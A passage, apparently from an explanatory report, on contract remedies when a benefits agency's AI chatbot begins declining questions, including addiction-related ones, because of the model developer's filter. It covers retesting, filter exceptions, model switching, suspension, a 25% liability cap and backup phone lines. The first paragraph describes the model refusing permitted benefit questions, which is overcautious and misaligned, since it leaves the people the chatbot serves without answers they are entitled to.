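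Before sending a written notice, the agency repeats the declined questions to rule out a temporary fault and checks that the benefit rules have not changed since staff wrote the answer key. The integrator cannot adjust the developer's filter, so it asks the developer for an exception or moves the chatbot to another model. Either change requires a new test, since a different model might answer the addiction questions but get the payment rules wrong.

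If ten days pass without a solution, the agency can suspend the chatbot, withhold payment to the extent the order allows, and end the order for cause. If removing the chatbot and moving its data cost $700,000, the integrator would owe at most $500,000 under GSA's cap of 25% of the $2 million order, and the agency would have to pay the other $200,000. The integrator might also dispute the termination by arguing that it neither made nor knew about the change, so the order should hold it responsible for the measured results, whatever their cause.

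While the chatbot is suspended, people still need answers about their benefits. The agency should have a staffed phone line or a second tested model ready before launch. Otherwise it may leave a faulty chatbot running because it has nothing to put in its place.
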